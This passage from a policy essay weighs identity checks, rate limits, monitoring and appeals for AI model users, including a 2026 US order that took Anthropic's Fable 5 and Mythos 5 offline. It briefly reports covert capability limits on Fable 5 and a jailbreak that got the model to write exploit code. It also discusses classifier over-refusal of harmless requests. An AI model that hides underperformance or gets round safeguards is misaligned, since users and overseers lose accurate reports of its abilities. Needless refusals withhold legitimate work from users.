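Newer designs are meant to restore some accountability. *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025) describes a credential that keeps its holder anonymous for a fixed number of uses. Anyone who exceeds the limit becomes publicly identifiable, and nobody can falsely accuse an honest user of exceeding it. This could deter people from running huge numbers of requests through one account. But it would also expose a busy researcher who lost count, and an attacker who needed only a few requests would stay anonymous.

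*STAR* (2026) proposes a way to cap each user's requests without linking those requests to one another. It mentions AI services for sensitive subjects such as health as one possible use. A person asking about an embarrassing illness might well prefer such a service. But if a company can't tell whether ten requests came from the same person, it can't notice when they add up to an attack.

A company has to decide how often to ask users for their credentials. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes an identity system for AI agents in China, compares asking once per session with asking at every call. If the company asks only at the start, a banned agent might keep working for hours until its session ends. If it asks at every call, a ban takes effect at the next call, but the company gets a complete record of what the agent does on its service.

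Anonymity is also easy to lose in ordinary use. Someone who proves only their age might then paste their CV into a prompt. Anonymous credentials protect people best against leaks of identity documents and against companies pooling their records, and much less against the company that reads their prompts.

### Watching what people do instead of who they are

A company could admit nearly everyone and look for misuse afterwards. This spares honest users the paperwork and can catch attackers who have valid passports. It works best against harm that takes many requests. If a fraudster plans to send 10,000 scam messages and the company closes the account after 200, it has prevented 98 percent of them. But closing an account doesn't stop an attacker who has already obtained the one working exploit they needed.

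For that reason, companies also use classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content and can block an answer before the user sees it. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons content raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, it reported that an improved version refused only 0.05 percent. Some of the refused requests may have been malicious, so the false alarm rate could be slightly lower.

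At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, someone who sends 100 requests a day would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one refusal each day. If a single refusal triggered a passport check, a company with a million such users could ask nearly 50,000 of them for documents every day.

The company could wait for a second refusal on the same day before checking a user. Only about 0.1 percent of these users, or 1,200 people, would reach that point if false alarms struck at random. But a vaccine researcher may trigger one every morning, while most users never trigger any. The company can avoid repeated checks for the same innocent work by checking the researcher once and remembering the result.

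Rate limits are simpler. A cap on requests slows everyone who reaches it, but the company doesn't have to judge anyone's purpose or read their prompts. The cap does little against an attacker with many accounts, so it needs to be combined with some way to stop people from opening them, which anonymous credentials can provide.

| Method | Burden on honest users | What it does well | How it fails |
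|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check at signup | Everyone provides documents | Makes it costly to open many accounts or return after a ban | Valid documents don't reveal intentions |
| Rate limit | Heavy users have to wait or verify | Slows bulk abuse | One request may be enough, and attackers can use many accounts |
| Monitoring | The company keeps and sometimes reads prompts | Finds patterns across many requests | Harm may come before detection |
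| Check triggered by behaviour | A small share of users provide documents | Puts the check where the risk is higher | Falls repeatedly on people in sensitive fields |

Monitoring also reduces privacy, because a company has to keep prompts to look for patterns in them. Prompts can reveal an illness, a failing marriage or a client's secrets, and other people may demand the stored copies. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had erased. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until September. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

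Some users would rather show a passport and have their prompts deleted. A law firm, for example, may be willing to prove who it is but have a strict duty to keep its clients' information confidential. Other users would rather stay anonymous and accept monitoring. For ordinary use, a company could let users choose either option, since each gives it some protection against abuse. For the most dangerous capabilities, it probably needs both identity checks and monitoring.

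### Giving wrongly rejected people a way back

Every method so far will still reject some honest people. What happens next may matter as much to them as the check itself.

**Help from a person** has the best evidence. In a randomised trial in Pennsylvania, the economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied about 30,000 elderly people who probably qualified for food aid but didn't receive it. Over nine months, 6 percent of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those sent a letter saying they probably qualified and 18 percent of those also offered help with the application by phone. Such help can therefore bring in many eligible people, although the additional enrollees were less needy on average than those who enrolled without prompting. An attacker might exploit the same help, a risk the trial did not examine.

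**Alternative documents** are in use but less thoroughly tested. According to FATF, Sweden's banking association and migration agency created an online process through which the agency confirms an asylum seeker's identity to a bank. The agency has already examined the applicant, who doesn't need a passport from the country they fled. FATF doesn't report how many people have opened accounts this way or whether any committed fraud. An AI company could accept similar confirmation from a government office or a university.

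**Reasons for refusal** help most when the applicant can fix the problem. An honest applicant who is told "Your licence expired in May" knows what to do, and a forger learns almost nothing from the same message. But a reseller who is told "We rejected you because four other accounts used this phone" might learn to buy more phones. A company can give full reasons for document problems and more general ones for suspected abuse, as long as a human reviewer sees the evidence in both cases. In Singapore, banks must document their risk assessments and provide a clear review process when they reject people or close their accounts.

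Deadlines, such as Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access, help only if missing them has a consequence. For example, the applicant could automatically receive temporary access with closer monitoring. No AI company has published a comparison of what happens with and without such a deadline.

**Sponsorship** could help researchers without an institution. A professional body, a former employer or an already approved laboratory would vouch for the applicant and risk its own access if the applicant misused the model. The nearest evidence comes from Canada's 2011 federal election, in which about 120,000 people without suitable identification voted after another voter vouched for them. An audit for Elections Canada estimated that officials made serious procedural mistakes, such as keeping incomplete records, in 42 percent of these cases, but it did not show that the voters were impostors.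 An AI company that relied on sponsors would still need good records to know whom to hold responsible.

Sponsors could also sell their endorsement, or become so cautious that they backed only people they had known for years. A company could start by giving a few sponsored researchers limited access and comparing their rate of confirmed misuse with that of researchers who applied through an institution. If the rates were similar, the company would have little reason to keep requiring applicants to have an employer.

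## Who should set the level of friction?

AI companies set most of the checks on their users, and their interests can lead them to make some checks too loose and others too strict. Governments could correct this, but when the US government tried to block foreigners from using two models in June 2026, Americans lost access too. The main AI safety bills of 2026 focus on how developers manage risk rather than how they identify users.

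### Why a company's choice can be wrong for everyone else

An AI company usually loses very little when a fraudster uses its model to empty a pensioner's bank account. If a check turns away an honest translator, the company loses the profit on one subscription and the translator bears the rest of the loss. But the company pays the full cost of running the check, and it also worries about lawsuits, bad publicity and rivals copying its model.

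The next table shows how this can go wrong in both directions. Check A screens for fraud, and check B verifies documents to stop rivals from distilling the model. Each check turns away 10,000 honest users, who would each have brought the company $30 of profit. The company bears 1 percent of the harm its model does to other people. All the numbers are assumptions.

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
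| Harm to other people prevented | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Loss to excluded users | $1 million | $2 million |
| Cost of running the check | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| **Net benefit to society** | **$8.5 million** | **–$1.6 million** |
| Company's share of the harm prevented | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Company's losses from copying prevented | $0 | $1 million |
| Company's lost profit | $300,000 | $300,000 |
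| **Net benefit to the company** | **–$700,000** | **$605,000** |

The company would skip check A, which society needs, and adopt check B, which does more harm than good. The example assumes that rivals gain the profit the company loses and that copying hurts only the company. If copying also spread dangerous skills or discouraged companies from developing new models, check B would be more valuable to society.

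Customers can push a company towards looser rules. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), and it said this "carries real costs for us with customers". The company also dropped hidden limits on what Fable 5 could do after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Fraud victims and people who never got an account have much less influence.

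Governments, by contrast, can push companies toward more friction. A company that could suddenly lose its best model has a strong reason to block anything that might alarm officials, even if most of what it blocks is harmless.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

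According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later described the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested less capable models, including one from Moonshot, and found that they could do the same.

If so, a foreign attacker could have switched models without losing anything, so displacement for this technique was close to 100 percent. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The government may also have feared that somebody would find a broader jailbreak, since only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos.

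Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its statement that day gave only one reason, "to ensure compliance", and did not mention difficulty verifying users' nationalities. The press first gave that explanation. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reported that the company had no way of applying the rule, and ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* reported that compliance would have required verifying every user's nationality. On 30 June, Anthropic confirmed that it had had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

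Anthropic already had an identity check. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported in April that the company was introducing one for a "small number of cases". The check was therefore not a response to the order, and it covered far too few people for Anthropic to sort Americans from foreigners on a Friday evening.

On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It revoked the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. Users got Fable 5 back the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and report malicious use to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable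 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but acknowledged that it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. As a result, an order aimed at foreigners increased false alarms for honest programmers of every nationality.

### Would nationality records have helped?

If Anthropic had recorded every user's nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, including businesses that had already built the models into their software. But collecting those records would have taken users a lot of time. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and its help page says verification typically takes under five minutes. If 200 million people had spent five minutes each, they would have lost about 17 million hours, and foreign users would still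 have been cut off.

The records would also have left out many of the people the order covered. A French engineer in Boston might use Fable through her American employer's account, or through an internal tool that calls the API. Greenberg Traurig warned that such indirect use by foreign staff could count as an export. Anthropic would have needed each business customer to check the nationality of its employees and contractors, and to block the foreign ones from using any software that used the models.

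Nationality records could also make such orders more common. The June order affected American customers too, so they had a reason to want it lifted. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, the government would have faced less pressure at home and might have left the order in place longer.

Nationality is a poor guide to intent. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while stopping a British hospital's security team. A defender of the rule could reply that some foreign governments can force their citizens to help them, which matters more than individual intent. But an intelligence service is also better able than most attackers to find an American who will open an account for it.

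The case does support keeping good records on the few organisations that use the most sensitive models. The government could approve the return of Mythos 5 to particular US organisations because Anthropic knew who they were. It could not do this for Fable's millions of anonymous users. This is an argument for identity checks on a narrow capability, but it gives little reason to ask every chatbot user for a passport.

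### Checking people who rent computers

The best-developed proposals for compulsory KYC in AI apply to companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) makes one such proposal. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify customers before renting them advanced AI chips, and a Chinese firm that could not legally buy the chips could use them over the internet instead.

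Egan and Heim proposed that the government set a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer runs. Cloud companies would identify customers above it, keep records, look for fraud and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. The government could then tell the company to cut that customer off. The companies already count chip-hours for billing, so they could apply the threshold without looking at what the customer was doing.

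Very few customers would reach a high threshold. Suppose it were 100 trillion trillion (10²⁶) calculations, a figure that one of the 2026 bills uses to define a frontier model. A chip that completes 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach it, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A passport check costs almost nothing by comparison, and a customer spending that much is unlikely to give up because of the paperwork.

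In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose giving cloud companies a larger role, including verifying what customers do and refusing service to those who break the rules. They think the companies could use billing and technical data to tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Checking finer details, such as which data a customer trained on, would require access to the customer's own code and data. They also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight, so the scheme would need several governments to join.

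Neither proposal would identify somebody who uses Claude to write scam emails. Heim and colleagues explicitly exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, and Egan and Heim exclude the computing power used to run models. A check on renting computers could reveal a laboratory training a powerful new model, but a criminal running an open-weight model on a few rented machines would fall far below the threshold. Friction matters much more for checks on model use, because they have to cover millions of people whose individual requests cost pennies.

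### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training projects. The rule would let the department exempt some companies and restrict customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

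Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that the rule drew its legal authority from a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but the 2021 order did not depend on it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

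Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick thought the rule could be burdensome. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, they compared it with the duties of banks and pointed out that its "expansive" definition covered services such as those that translate website names into internet addresses. Those services have little to do with training AI. According to *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), most members of i2Coalition, a trade body for internet infrastructure firms, are small or medium-sized, and a small firm has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of an identification programme.

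The rule also shares a problem with the June order. It applies only to foreign customers, but a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information, so Americans would face some friction too.

### Would the bills of 2026 make companies identify users?

The main AI safety bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would not directly set the level of friction. It would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The bill's list of what the plan must cover includes risk thresholds, the security of the model's weights and the response to serious incidents, but not customer verification. LegiScan lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

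A duty to check customers could still arise indirectly. Government-licensed verifiers would assess whether the very largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and a verifier might decide that a developer needed stricter customer checks. Under the bill, catastrophic risk is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. That standard is a weak guide to friction, because whether another check is worthwhile depends on what it adds, and a very useful model could pass with careless checks or excessive ones.

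The bill would also replace improvised shutdowns with a set procedure, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. The federal government could restrict a model because of such a risk only through this procedure. An official who cited a different national security concern might still be able to use export controls, so the bill might not have prevented the June order.

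Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, is also about developers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes rules for outside evaluators, company security and blocking dangerous models, but no duty to verify users. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a court that the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft did not contain everything the company would like to see in law, so the omission of user verification doesn't prove that Anthropic opposes it.

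Two other proposals do involve verification, but for different purposes. The US Senate's *S. 3062* (2025) would require AI chatbots to verify users' ages, which would not stop an adult criminal. A discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner covers AI agents that act for people on other websites. As DLA Piper (2026) describes it, NIST would identify ways for websites to confirm that an agent is registered and that its user has authorised it. An online shop could use such a credential to check that the agent may spend your money, but not to find out whether you plan to misuse the model behind it.

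### Let the companies decide

Companies know more than anyone else about how people use their models, and they can change a rule quickly. Anthropic built and tested a new classifier in under three weeks in June, while the Commerce Department's rule was still a proposal more than a year after publication. A law that named the dangerous capabilities of early 2024 would now cover many things that any open-weight model can do.

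But the companies' choices also affect who succeeds in other industries. Axios points out that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Suppose two testing firms are equally good but only one gets Mythos. That firm finds more flaws, earns more public credits for them and wins more clients. Anthropic accepts a recent public credit as evidence that a firm deserves access, so early approval could help the firm qualify again later while its rival fell further behind.

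The AI companies have a financial interest in these decisions too. Selective access lets them charge for capabilities they consider too dangerous for general sale, and OpenAI sells its own security products, so it may be vetting competitors. There is no evidence that either company has shown favouritism, but neither publishes how many firms it refuses or why, so an outsider couldn't detect it.

### Let governments set a minimum

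A company that checks its customers may lose business to one that doesn't. If Anthropic asks for documents before helping with exploits and a rival with an equally good model doesn't, honest testers will go to the rival to save time, and so will attackers. Anthropic then loses sales without preventing much harm. A legal minimum for both companies removes the rival's advantage and makes attackers less likely to switch companies. The shell company experiments suggest that licensed and inspected firms check their customers much more reliably.

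If officials set the level of friction, their own lopsided incentives could lead them to set it too high. A minister may have to explain to the legislature why an attacker got through, but not why a freelancer gave up on a form. Banks responded to a similar imbalance by turning away harmless customers, and it took decades for international standard-setters to tell them to stop.

A law could counter this by setting a maximum level of friction as well as a minimum. It could require a document check for exploit writing but forbid companies to demand one for ordinary use unless they had evidence of abuse. It could also make companies publish how many people they reject, so that the public could see excessive caution as easily as a breach.

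Even a good national law would not bind a Chinese developer selling to customers outside the United States, and it could not recall an open-weight model. It also would not guarantee good decisions under pressure. Anthropic says it wants governments to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but the June order came with no such process.

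### Let an independent body accredit users once

A virologist or security tester who needs models from three companies currently has to apply three times. If 10,000 people did that and each check cost $30, the total would be $900,000, compared with $300,000 if each person had one check that all three companies accepted. An independent accreditor would also have no security products to sell and no rivals to hold back. It could spend longer on hard cases, such as a skilled researcher without an employer, because every provider could use the result.

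A shared mistake would be much worse, however. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest applicants. If three companies made their mistakes independently, all three would reject only one or two of the 10,000, but if they relied on the same accreditor, all three would reject 500. The real difference would be smaller, since someone with an expired passport would probably fail all three checks even if the companies ran them separately.

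Shared blacklists have the same problem. If AI companies told one another whom they had banned, a fraudster banned from Claude could not just move to ChatGPT. But if a criminal had used someone's stolen passport, the passport's owner could be locked out of every frontier model, perhaps without knowing who had blacklisted them. Competitors who agree not to serve somebody may also break competition law. For this reason, Egan and Heim asked the US government for guidance on what cloud companies could lawfully share.

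Sharing approvals instead of refusals would avoid much of the danger. An approved tester could show the same credential to every company, and a rejected tester could still apply to each one directly. If companies did share bans, they could limit them to serious confirmed misuse and delete each entry after a fixed time unless someone renewed it. A fraudster banned for a lesser offense could still move to another company, but an innocent person would be less likely to lose access everywhere at once.

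The accreditor would also need supervision. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that evaluators who certify themselves under Anthropic's draft bill would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits". Accreditors paid by applicants could do the same, and an attacker would look for the most lenient one. It would help if the accreditor could lose its licence for careless approvals, but if it faced no penalty for careless refusals, it would soon become as cautious as the banks.

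### Impose no identity duty at all

Opponents of compulsory checks worry most about how the documents are handled. The US Government Accountability Office has warned about sensitive identity data being concentrated in a few verification firms, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. In April 2026, Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers vetoed an age verification bill because of the privacy risks of collecting documents and biometric data. A legal duty to run checks would also be hard to remove if it failed, as banking shows, whereas a company can drop a useless check at any time.

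This argument is persuasive for ordinary chatbots, where good substitutes are easy to find and most users are harmless. It is weaker for a model that can attack a power grid. If nobody could verify applicants for such a model, its developer would have to offer it to everyone, to no one, or only to organisations the developer already knew. The third option is roughly what happened with the first version of Mythos, and it put independent researchers at a disadvantage.

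Rejecting a legal duty also wouldn't stop companies from demanding whatever documents they choose, and Persona would still hold copies of people's passports. Someone whose main concern is privacy might do better to support a law that limits what companies may collect and how long they may keep it.

### Dividing the decision

Several bodies could share the decision. A government could name the few capabilities that require a check, set the minimum and maximum burden, and inspect the results. Licensed accreditors could decide whether a tester or laboratory qualifies. The AI company could still suspend an account whose requests looked dangerous, because only the company can see those requests, but it could no longer choose which security firms can compete.

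Building this would probably take years. The US government already helps review applicants for Anthropic's most sensitive security tier, but that programme is private and Anthropic can change its rules. Without waiting for a law, companies could at least publish how many people apply, how many they refuse and how long decisions take. Lawmakers would need those figures to set a sensible minimum or maximum level of friction.
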